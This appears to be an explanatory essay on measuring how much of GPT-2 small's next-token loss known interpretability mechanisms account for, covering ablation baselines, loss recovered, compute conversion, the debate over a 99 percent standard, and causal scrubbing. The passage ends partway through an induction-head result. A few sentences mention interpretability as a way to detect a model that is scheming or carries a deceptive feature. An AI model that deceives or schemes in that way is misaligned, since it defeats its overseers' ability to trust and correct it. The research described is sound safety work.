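# How Much of GPT-2 Small's Next-Token Loss Known Mechanisms Explain

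## GPT-2 small, its loss and the mechanisms found in it

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current AI assistants. Its only task is to take a stretch of text and output a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It is tiny and rather poor at this task compared with current models, but it has become a standard model to study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its outputs. Anyone can download its weights, and it shares many of its components with far more advanced models, as Polo Club's *Transformer Explainer* notes. Researchers were still publishing new experiments on it in November 2026, for example in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

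These experiments have found a fair number of mechanisms, meaning stated computations that identified parts of the model carry out. As of December 2026, nobody has published a measured figure for the share of the whole model's predictive skill that these mechanisms account for. The percentages in circulation measure narrower things, such as how well a group of components completes one kind of sentence, or how closely the model's predictions track a table of word pairs. This gap is typical of the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic explanation, since an analysis can find a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

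### The model

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four sizes of GPT-2 trained on WebText, about 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, excluding Wikipedia. OpenAI has not published the full training set, so researchers usually measure the model's loss on other text. The smallest model has 124 million parameters, though the 2019 paper gives 117 million, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of up to 1,024 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation.

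The computation starts by replacing each token with its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and adding a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of what researchers call the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both add their output to the stream:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

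Nothing overwrites the stream. A component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors at the same positions, transforms the average, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" the positions it gives large weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer operate independently and that their outputs add up, so it makes sense to ask what a particular head does.

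The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to 768 numbers. After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the final vector and takes its dot product with each of the 50,257 token embeddings, the same embeddings it uses for input. These products are the logits, one score per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

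The parts' contributions to performance need not add up, even though their outputs are summed in the residual stream. This is because a later layer's output depends on what earlier layers added to the stream, and because softmax is nonlinear.

Most of the known mechanisms in GPT-2 small are attention heads, but attention holds only 28.3 million of the model's parameters, according to *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator. The MLPs hold 56.7 million and the token embeddings 38.6 million. Elhage and colleagues said in 2021 that they had had much less success with MLPs, and later results are still partial. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, identified 27 neurons in GPT-2 small's last MLP that act together as a kind of routing program, but the knowledge they route remains entangled across about 3,040 other neurons.

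### Next-token loss

Next-token loss scores the model's probabilities against real text. For a single token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then minus its natural logarithm. This is the token's surprisal. The loss is the average surprisal over all the predicted tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token | the tokens before it)

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", with invented probabilities:

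| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The cat | sat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The cat sat | on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The cat sat on | the | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The cat sat on the | mat | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The surprisals sum to 9.03, and dividing by five gives a loss of 1.81 nats. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.82 nats.

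The token "cat" accounts for 43 percent of the total loss in this example. Doubling its probability to 0.04 would reduce the loss by 0.69 nats, while raising the probability of "the" from 0.60 to 0.90 would reduce it by only 0.41. A mechanism that predicts easy tokens correctly can therefore account for many correct predictions but reduce the loss only slightly.

Loss also depends heavily on the text. Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 29.41 on WikiText-2 and 65.85 on the Penn Treebank. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and on these benchmarks the average is over words instead of tokens. The losses are therefore 3.38 and 4.19 nats per word, a difference of 0.8 nats with the same weights.

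### The known mechanisms

A bigram prediction uses only the current token, as when a model predicts "Obama" after "Barack". A transformer can make such predictions through the direct path, the route from a token's embedding to the output that involves no attention to other tokens. Elhage and colleagues use the term for the route that also skips the MLPs, and they point out that it can affect only bigram statistics. Because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for input and output, this route is symmetric (leaving normalisation aside), so it scores "Barack" after "Obama" just as highly as "Obama" after "Barack". One-way pairings must come from somewhere else, and Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found that the parameters that produce bigram predictions cluster in the first MLP.

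N-gram predictions widen the context to the last n − 1 tokens and take their probabilities from counts in a corpus. After "the United", the counts will strongly favour "States". A table of counts can match the model's predictions without showing which heads or neurons produce them, so an n-gram match describes behaviour but does not count as a mechanism until someone identifies those parts.

Induction heads handle repetition within a text. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2. Given only the token "N", the model spreads its probability over common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. Two heads are enough for the simplest version of this effect. A head in an earlier layer attends from "athan" to the "N" before it and adds the information that "N" came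 just before to the stream at "athan". At the second "N", the query of an induction head in a later layer matches this information, so the induction head attends to "athan" and raises its logit.

It is not fully settled how much induction heads matter in a full model. Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads, together with looser versions that match similar as well as identical tokens, produce most of the improvement in a model's predictions later in a text. The evidence was causal for small models without MLPs but only correlational for larger models with MLPs.

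A task circuit is a set of model parts and connections that together carry out one specific task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the best-known one in GPT-2 small, a set of 26 attention heads that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers test such circuits on sentences generated for the task, and often score them by a measure other than loss. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the two names' logits. These scores don't measure how often the circuit is needed in ordinary text.

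### Ablation

Researchers find out what a part does by ablating it, or switching it off, and seeing what changes. The result depends on what they put in its place, as with the induction head at the second "N" in the "Nathan" example.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This removes the boost to "athan", but it also removes any constant output that the head adds on every text, which later layers may rely on. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and suspected this was why.

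Mean ablation replaces the head's actual output with its average output over a set of reference texts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes the information specific to this text, provided that this information varies across the reference texts. An average over sentences that all begin with "Nathan", for example, would leave the boost more or less intact. Wang and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their own task, where every sentence repeats one of the names, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

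Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different text, say "Nancy and Mary went to the store. N", which promotes "ancy". This removes a correct signal and adds a wrong one, so the loss on the original sentence will probably rise more than under mean ablation. An advantage of the method is that the head really does produce the inserted output, whereas it may never produce an average or a vector of zeros. A figure for a head's importance is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which replacement was used.

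### Three questions about an explanation

The question of how much of GPT-2 small is explained by bigrams could mean at least three different things, and Chang and Bergen's experiments on English web text are relevant to all of them.

It could mean how well a simple rule imitates the model. Across tokens, the surprisals of the full GPT-2 small correlate with those of a bigram model at 0.624. This does not mean that bigrams explain 62 percent of anything. Adding 2 nats to every bigram surprisal would leave the correlation at exactly 0.624 while making the bigram model's loss 2 nats worse. Imitation is also weak evidence about mechanism. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture on the task of completing sentences with the right name. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8 percent accurate, yet the smallest set of heads that carried the answer had three members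 in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. (Three is far fewer than the 26 in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, largely because He and colleagues looked for the smallest set that could transfer an answer from one prompt to another, and not for every head involved in working it out.)

How much a mechanism explains could also mean how much the model's predictions suffer when it is removed. Chang and Bergen isolated a bigram subnetwork, a sparse subset of the model's parameters, in each of several models from GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models. Ablating it badly damaged the models' predictions, and they then generated text that repeated a single frequent token. Ablating a random subset of the same size and layout had almost no effect. The damage doesn't measure how much bigram predictions contribute, because later computations build on the same early parameters and fail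 along with them.

Removing a component can also understate its importance. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying the name only when the usual heads are removed. They also found that the model still performed the name task well when they knocked out any single MLP other than the first, but could not perform it at all when they knocked out all the later MLPs together.

Finally, it could mean how well the model performs when only the explained computation is left. Chang and Bergen set every parameter outside the subnetwork to zero, except the embeddings and the normalisation parameters. In GPT-2 small, the remaining subnetwork's surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.979. This is good evidence that the subnetwork makes bigram predictions, but no evidence that it achieves 98 percent of GPT-2 small's performance, because even a near-perfect copy of a bigram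 model does not use anything before the current token.

Removing a part of a model and keeping only that part can give opposite estimates of how much of the loss reduction it explains. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3 nats and an uninformed baseline has a loss of 8. If two parts perform consecutive steps of one computation, removing either raises the loss to 8, so each appears to explain the whole 5-nat reduction. Keeping only one of them also gives a loss of 8, which suggests that it explains none of the reduction. If the two parts instead duplicate each other, the loss is 3 whether one is removed or only one is kept, so each appears to explain the whole reduction only when it is kept alone.

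Of the three, isolation comes closest to what a share of the loss should mean. Researchers usually report the result as loss recovered, the fraction of the gap between a baseline's loss and the model's own that the explanation closes. Causal scrubbing is a demanding version of this test that relies on resampling. Chang and Bergen suggested starting from the bigram subnetwork, adding known circuits back, and trying to shrink the gap to the full model. More recently, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, set out to replace every attention and MLP component of GPT-2 with more interpretable substitutes, but to explain individual behaviours rather than the model's total loss.

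## Choosing a baseline and a standard for the share explained

Loss recovered places an explanation on a scale where a baseline counts as 0 and the model's own loss counts as 1:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss under the explanation) / (baseline loss − the model's own loss)

The loss under the explanation is the model's loss after researchers remove or replace everything the explanation leaves out. If this loss is higher than the baseline loss, the share explained is negative. The share explained can be 68 percent or 99 percent for the same explanation, depending on which baseline researchers choose.

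The model's own loss on web text is easier to settle. *reproducing gpt2*, a guide in the documentation for the open-source training program nanoGPT, lists a loss of 3.12 nats for GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the WebText corpus. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports 3.139 on its own evaluation set. Other evaluations start from different values, such as the 3.929 nats in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). All three losses in the formula should therefore be measured on the same passages, cut to the same length. Length matters because a model predicts worse near the start of a passage, where it has little context.

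### The possible baselines

Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.82 nats on any text. Anyone can reproduce this baseline, but it is very easy to beat, so an explanation gets credit even if it includes little more than the fact that "the" is a common token.

Zero ablation is a common baseline for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's output from a small number of learned features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes running the model three times on the same text. The first run leaves the model unchanged, the second replaces one layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third replaces it with zeros. The loss from the third run is the baseline.

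Setting a component's output to zero can make a model far worse than uniform guessing, because the later layers never received such inputs in training. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a loss of 132.27 nats for GPT-2 small with the output of its first MLP set to zero. Against that baseline, uniform guessing would count as recovering 94 percent of the loss. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists a substitute at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that adds 0.142 nats to the loss and recovers 98.6 percent. Its baseline must therefore be about 10 nats above the model's own loss, so probably around 13 nats, which is also worse than uniform guessing.

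Zeroing a component sometimes barely raises the loss. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that zeroing one attention layer of the larger model Pythia-2.8B raised the loss by only 0.035 nats. A substitute for that layer raised it by 0.014 nats and so scored 60 percent. This substitute added a tenth as much loss as the GPT-2 small substitute but got a much lower score.

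Mean ablation usually raises the loss less than zero ablation does. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) scored the same substitutes at layer 8 of GPT-2 small against both baselines. The smallest recovered 91.5 percent against zeros and 87.6 percent against the mean, and the largest recovered 98.0 and 97.0 percent. Since each substitute's loss is the same in both comparisons, mean ablation must have raised the loss only about two thirds as much as zero ablation. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mean on the grounds that zeros push a network away from its normal values and so inflate the baseline. Both conventions are still in use, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that their scores are not comparable.

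An overall average can also be a bad replacement. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, replacing the model's value along a single direction in GPT-2's residual stream with its overall average raised the loss from 3.929 to 4.728 nats. Using the average for the same position in the text raised it only to 3.933. Nearly all of the 0.8-nat increase came from inserting a value that was wrong for the position, and very little from losing information about the particular text.

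In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson try to remove this kind of damage by replacing a part's output with the constant vector that gives the model the lowest loss. They find this vector by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. They also prove that no other replacement that ignores the current text can do less damage. For example, the expected loss from resampling is the average of the losses that the inserted vectors would each cause if used as a constant. None of those losses is lower than the optimal constant's, so their average can't be either.

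Li and Janson argue that an ablation can hurt a model by deleting information about the text, but also by inserting information that is false or contradicts the rest of the computation, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures what the part contributed. They tested this on GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences with the right name, and measured damage by how far the predictions moved from the intact model's rather than by next-token loss. For the median attention head or MLP, the optimal constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeros, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as the mean. Most of the damage from the usual methods was spoofing, at least on this task. If the 33 percent also held for some part on ordinary text, an explanation of that part that recovered 90 percent against mean ablation would recover only about 70 percent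 against optimal ablation.

The remaining baselines come from counting tokens and don't require anyone to damage the model. The best possible loss for a predictor that ignores the text so far is the Shannon entropy of the token frequencies, as *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) sets out:

H₁ = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of tokens in the corpus that are w. The loss from predicting these frequencies at every position is also a lower limit on the loss under optimal ablation of the whole model. If we replaced the final vector with a constant, the model would output the same probabilities at every position, and no fixed set of probabilities has a lower average loss than the token frequencies.

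A bigram baseline also uses the current token, so its best possible loss is never higher than H₁. It takes more care to compute because most of the roughly 2.5 billion possible token pairs never occur in any given corpus, and a table that gives an unseen pair zero probability has infinite loss if that pair appears in the evaluation text. The counts should come from different text than the evaluation, with some probability set aside for unseen pairs.

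Single-token frequencies are a better baseline than bigram predictions for a full inventory of GPT-2 small's mechanisms, because bigram prediction is one of those mechanisms and would score 0 by definition against a bigram baseline. The bigram baseline suits the narrower question of how much of the model's use of earlier context an explanation captures.

### A worked example

Suppose that GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.3 nats on some text and that an explanation achieves 4.0. The bigram loss of 5.5 in this table is illustrative, and the first row borrows the zero-ablation loss reported above:

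| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP set to zero | 132.27 | 99.5% |
| Uniform guessing | 10.82 | 91% |
| Bigram predictions | 5.50 | 68% |

The second row is (10.82 − 4.0) / (10.82 − 3.3), or 6.82 / 7.52. The third is 1.5 / 2.2. In every row the explanation's loss is 0.7 nats higher than the model's, so the explanation typically gives the correct token about half the probability that the model does. A reader who has the raw losses can see this and recompute the percentage for any baseline.

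Even a perfect predictor would have some of the model's 3.3 nats of loss, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nothing before the first "Nathan" in a story determines that the character will have that name. This unavoidable loss, the entropy rate of the text, does not affect either the 91 or the 68 percent. If it is 2 nats, the avoidable loss is 3.5 nats for the bigram baseline, 2.0 for the explanation and 1.3 for the model. The 2 nats cancel in both subtractions, so the result is still 68 percent. Dividing the losses themselves (3.3 / 4.0 is 83 percent) would be a mistake, because the unavoidable loss does not cancel in that ratio.

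The model's own loss of 3.3 nats should also not be counted as unexplained, because it measures what the model fails to predict and so contains no skill for a mechanism to account for. This applies even to the part of the loss that a better model avoids. On OpenWebText, GPT-2 small's loss is 3.12 nats and that of GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, is 2.54. At least 0.58 nats of GPT-2 small's loss are therefore avoidable, but avoiding them takes skill that GPT-2 small lacks.

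### Converting loss into training compute

Loss recovered treats every nat as equal, but the later ones cost much more to gain. By nanoGPT's figures, the step from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium cuts the loss by 0.28 nats and takes 226 million more parameters. The step from GPT-2 large to GPT-2 XL cuts it by 0.13 and takes 784 million more. Researchers often summarise this pattern with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs:

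loss = E + k / C^α

C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are fitted constants. When α is 0.15, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 100 times as much compute.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore proposed reporting how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one containing the substitute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calculate a similar figure, which they call pretraining compute recovered, from the model's own training curve. They find the point in training where the model first reached the explanation's loss, and divide the compute spent up to that point by the total.

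The next table does this for the worked example, using an invented training curve with a floor of 2 nats and an α of 0.15. The loss is 2 + 1.3 / c^0.15, where c is the share of compute spent so far.

| Loss under the explanation (nats) | Recovered from uniform guessing | Recovered from bigrams | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 71% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 4.0 | 91% | 68% | 6% |
| 3.6 | 96% | 86% | 25% |
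| 3.4 | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The explanation that recovers 91 percent of the loss has the same loss as a model that has done 6 percent of its training. Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast in a real model. With their largest sparse autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 recovered 98.2 percent of the loss against zero ablation, but its loss was that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The bottom of the training scale is also plausible, since *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models' predictions resemble single-token frequencies early in training and then bigram frequencies, before becoming more nuanced.

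Lucius Bushnaq has argued for the compute scale because a linear one misleads people about how much worse a model has become. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is a much bigger deterioration than one from 4.5 to 5.0. An explanation could miss half or even 90 percent of what a model has learned and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat, because the part it captures handles the common cases. Bushnaq considers loss recovered worse than the raw loss, since readers can't interpret it without the model's loss and the baseline, and papers don't always give both.

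The diagnosis seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, but the conversion has problems of its own.

One drawback of this standard is the extra work of getting other models or checkpoints to compare with. OpenAI released GPT-2 small's final weights but no checkpoints from its training, so someone has to train a replica. The obvious replica, trained on OpenWebText, doesn't quite match the original. It reaches a loss of about 2.85 nats on that dataset, while the original scores 3.12 and gets to 2.85 only after fine-tuning on the same data. On the replica's training curve, the original without fine-tuning would look like a model that had not finished training.

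A model's own training curve tends to give higher figures than a scaling law does, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is usually worse than a model whose whole run was planned for that amount of compute. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that comparing the figure across models assumes the models used their compute with similar efficiency.

The result also depends on which part of the model is replaced. Zeroing the Pythia attention layer raised the loss by 0.035 nats. On the invented curve above, a rise of that size would still count as 84 percent of the compute recovered, even though replacing a layer with zeros explains nothing about it. One remedy is to rescale the figure so that ablating the part scores 0, as loss recovered does. This makes scores for different parts easier to compare, but it again requires choosing which ablation to use.

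Another reply to Bushnaq is that a substitute can be useful for some practical task even if it loses a lot of effective compute, so researchers should test it on such tasks. That may be true, but those tests wouldn't measure what share of the model researchers understand.

As Bushnaq acknowledges, a high score on either scale does not prove understanding. A perfect copy of the network would score perfectly without explaining how the network works. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives another example, from a test of single weights. The researchers write a rule for when a weight matters, remove the weight everywhere, and restore it only where the rule applies. The rule "always" scores a perfect 1, but we learn nothing about the weight from it. Anyone reporting a share of the loss therefore also needs to describe how simple and specific the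 explanation is.

### The argument for 99 percent

Whatever scale researchers use, they have to decide what score is high enough. Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues debated this at length in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for a very high standard. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against it.

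Shlegeris pointed out that an explanation can recover most of the loss without explaining any of the parts of a model that are "actually smart". On a scale of loss from mean ablation to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4, but it lacks the abilities that make GPT-4 worth worrying about. Shlegeris thought explanations might need "many nines of reliability".

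GPT-2 small achieves 93 percent of GPT-2 XL's reduction in loss on OpenWebText relative to uniform guessing, with less than a tenth of the parameters. An explanation of 93 percent of GPT-2 XL's reduction might therefore include nothing that GPT-2 XL does better than GPT-2 small.

Greenblatt put the threshold at about 99 percent for large models, based on what he called napkin math. He estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98 percent of the loss, relative to a baseline of single-token or bigram frequencies, performs only as well as its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90 percent might then cover only behaviour that was never a safety concern. He also wanted to convert losses to training compute, and said the exact numbers needed checking.

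Nanda called the GPT-3.5 comparison compelling but was unconvinced that anything like 99 percent was necessary, for several reasons.

One argument for accepting a partial account is that it can be useful if it captures the gist of how a model does something, or explains an important part of it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt didn't deny this, but they wanted to see the usefulness demonstrated in comparison with simpler methods before treating a mediocre score as a sign of progress. Nanda accepted that some goals, such as listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one, need a standard of around 99.9 percent.

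Nanda also argued that some of the missing performance may come from the ablations. Mean ablation disturbs the scale that the normalisation steps rely on, resampling can insert odd information, and an ablated head may have been cancelling part of another head's output. Shlegeris asked why the error shouldn't just mean that the explanation was wrong. The later results on GPT-2 small support Nanda to some extent, since both the position-specific average and the optimal constant did far less damage than the standard replacements. They also provide a way to test his argument, because if a better replacement doesn't reduce the error, the explanation is probably at fault. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which would also account for disruption caused by the ablations.

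Finally, Nanda suspected that the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are concentrated in a few crucial places where one is right and the other is wrong, rather than spread out as a 1 percent improvement everywhere. I think this is the most interesting of the replies, but it's at least as much an argument against relying on a percentage as an argument for accepting a lower one. If an explanation fails on one token in a thousand, and the surprisal of those tokens rises from 0.1 to 5 nats, the average loss rises by 0.005 nats. In the worked example, the explanation would still recover 99.8 percent of the loss against bigrams, even if those were the only tokens that mattered.

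The meaning of the 99 percent figure also depends on the baseline. On the invented curve, 99 percent recovered corresponds to 89 percent of the training compute when measured from bigrams, but only 69 percent when measured from uniform guessing. Greenblatt derived the threshold from the gap between two particular models, and there is no reason to expect the same number to be right for GPT-2 small.

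A smaller model's performance is a more concrete standard. Greenblatt said he would be very impressed by explanations of arbitrary parts of GPT-2 medium that were good enough, if applied to every part, to perform as well as GPT-2 small. On OpenWebText, that means a loss of 3.12 nats, compared with 2.84 for the full model. This recovers 96 percent of the loss when the baseline is uniform guessing, or 89 percent when it is the illustrative bigram model. Shlegeris suggested choosing tasks at which a large model is far better than a small one and trying to explain 80 percent of the difference. Under both proposals, an explanation gets no credit for what a weaker model can already do. For GPT-2 small, the equivalent would be to train a smaller model on similar text and test whether the explanation performs better.

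Readers of the debate disagreed about whether to aim for a complete account. John Wentworth thought 99 percent was a sensible everyday standard, but for a different kind of result: showing that a small set of variables determines some other part of the computation. Such a finding rules out many possible influences before anyone knows the full mechanism. Rohin Shah replied that interpretability researchers already look for small sets like this, and that they mainly struggle to find one that reaches 99 percent, even for a single behaviour.

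### Full understanding

Two years later, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of understanding networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares such understanding to using a debugger instead of guessing at a program's faults from its output. A full account could distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, such as whether or not a model is scheming. It might also stay useful when future models look very different from current ones.

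Gao doesn't set a percentage. He writes that the strongest tests researchers can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so progress means passing gradually stricter ones. One such test replaces a model's activations with values simulated from a written explanation and checks whether the model still performs well. Another applies causal scrubbing to a circuit. As an example of progress, Gao cites OpenAI's work on models trained from scratch to have few connections. About half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain some of these models' behaviours, whereas the name circuit in GPT-2 small needed 26 whole heads. These explanations are simpler, but the models were built to be interpretable, and Gao only guesses that the methods could extend to existing models.

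A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems learn more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even answering one specific question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter added that self-repair, like that of GPT-2 small's backup heads, makes even approximate arguments difficult in practice.

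The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has looked for the limits of full understanding in much smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC counts something as an explanation if it yields a mechanistic estimate of the model's performance, meaning one deduced from the weights without running the model on examples and counting its mistakes.

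ARC judges such estimates in two ways. The first tests whether the deduction gets as close to the true accuracy as a random sample of test cases would with the same amount of computation. The second, called surprise accounting, counts in bits the unexplained coincidences the explanation relies on, and adds how surprising the model's accuracy still is given the explanation. ARC calls a model fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights.

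The smallest model that ARC works through has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the model computes a simple linear function, and checked the coefficients in every region. From this it deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have required tens of thousands of test cases to do as well. The surprise totalled around 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four of the regions, and 22 for the near-perfect balance of the coefficients in the other two. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation involved.

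Checking every region quickly becomes impractical as models get deeper. ARC believes that it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters, but not the next one it studied seriously, which has 432. This model finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC identified neurons that track the largest number so far, and used the idea to hand-build a network that reaches 99 percent. But it could not match most of the trained model's neurons to the hand-built ones, or use what it knew to estimate the trained model's accuracy well. ARC has posed this as an open challenge and says that matching sampling on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough. Jacob Hilton (2026) still presented it as a practical intermediate target that can be surprisingly hard to reach in his August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

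This standard is much stricter than any percentage of loss recovered. An "explanation" that keeps the entire network recovers 100 percent of the loss but doesn't help anyone deduce how well the network performs. GPT-2 small has almost 290,000 times as many parameters as the model on which ARC failed to meet this standard, and its task is far messier. Every existing account of GPT-2 small would fail the standard too, so researchers can't yet use it to tell a better account from a worse one. To compare accounts, they still have to replace parts of the model and run it on text.

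## Testing an explanation by causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a method for making those replacements. Researchers write down an explanation precisely, and the method determines which parts of the model to replace and which values may replace them. Redwood Research introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) to score a whole explanation with a single number. Before then, researchers had mostly devised a new test for each explanation and used their own judgment to interpret the result.

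If a part's output contains no information that matters for the prediction, replacing it with the same part's output on a random other text should barely change the loss. If all that matters about the output is whether some condition holds, swapping it between two texts that agree on the condition should also barely change the loss. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in the same run, and measures the loss.

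### The procedure

Researchers first choose a set of texts and a quantity to explain, usually the loss. They then draw two graphs. The first shows the model's computation, divided into the parts the explanation refers to, with arrows showing which part feeds which. The second shows the explanation. It is smaller, and each of its nodes stands for something a person can understand, such as "the current token". Researchers match each node of the explanation to one node of the model. According to the explanation, anything in the model's graph without a match is irrelevant.

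The test then works backwards from the model's output:

1. Pick a reference text at random. Its actual next token will be used for scoring.
2. List the nodes that feed directly into the output.
3. For the irrelevant ones, take the values they have on a random other text.
4. For each of the others, draw a text on which the matching node of the explanation has the same value as on the reference text. Treat it as the new reference text for that node, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for whatever feeds the node, until reaching the model's input.
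5. Compute the output from these values and score it against the next token of the original reference text.
6. Repeat for many reference texts, and compare the average loss with the intact model's.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the correct output is yes. D's value may come from any input with the same correct output, such as (8, 0, 4). In that input, the first number is greater than 3 and the second is not, so A's value may come from (9, 1, 2) and B's from (1, 2, 6). C's value may come from any input. If the explanation is right, the network still outputs yes, even though its parts take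 their values from different inputs.

Causal scrubbing visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. Redwood's experiment on induction used a simpler version, in which the explanation was a list of the connections that matter. The listed connections carried information from the real text, and all other connections carried information from a single other text.

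An explanation fails when scrubbing raises the loss substantially, because the model must then depend on something the researchers treated as irrelevant. This could be information about the text or some normal relationship between the model's parts that the swaps disrupted, which was Nanda's worry about resampling. The test does not distinguish between the two.

Passing the test shows that the information the explanation keeps is enough to preserve the average loss on these texts, but not that all of it is necessary. An explanation that keeps the whole model always passes, so Redwood's researchers started with broad claims and made them more specific, tracking how far the score fell at each step.

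Causal scrubbing also allows any redrawing of the model's graph that gives the same output on every input. The same researchers' early draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, described this as one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. In the extreme case, someone could redraw the whole model as a lookup table, which would be a valid graph but have nothing to do with how the network works.

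### Induction in a two-layer model

Redwood's best-known result concerns induction heads in a transformer much simpler than GPT-2 small, with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Redwood ran the model on 300-token passages from OpenWebText. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads, and one head in the first layer mostly attended to the previous token.

The researchers measured the loss only where the current token was on a list of tokens for which induction tends to help. To make the list, they compared a table of bigram probabilities with a version that gave extra weight to whatever had followed the same token earlier in the passage. A token qualified if the second version's average loss was lower by at least a small margin. They didn't check whether induction gave the right answer at any particular position, because they also wanted to explain what determines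 when the model uses induction.

The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these tokens. Running the two induction heads on a different text, and the rest of the model on the real one, raised the loss to 0.213. All percentages below are shares of this 0.053 difference.

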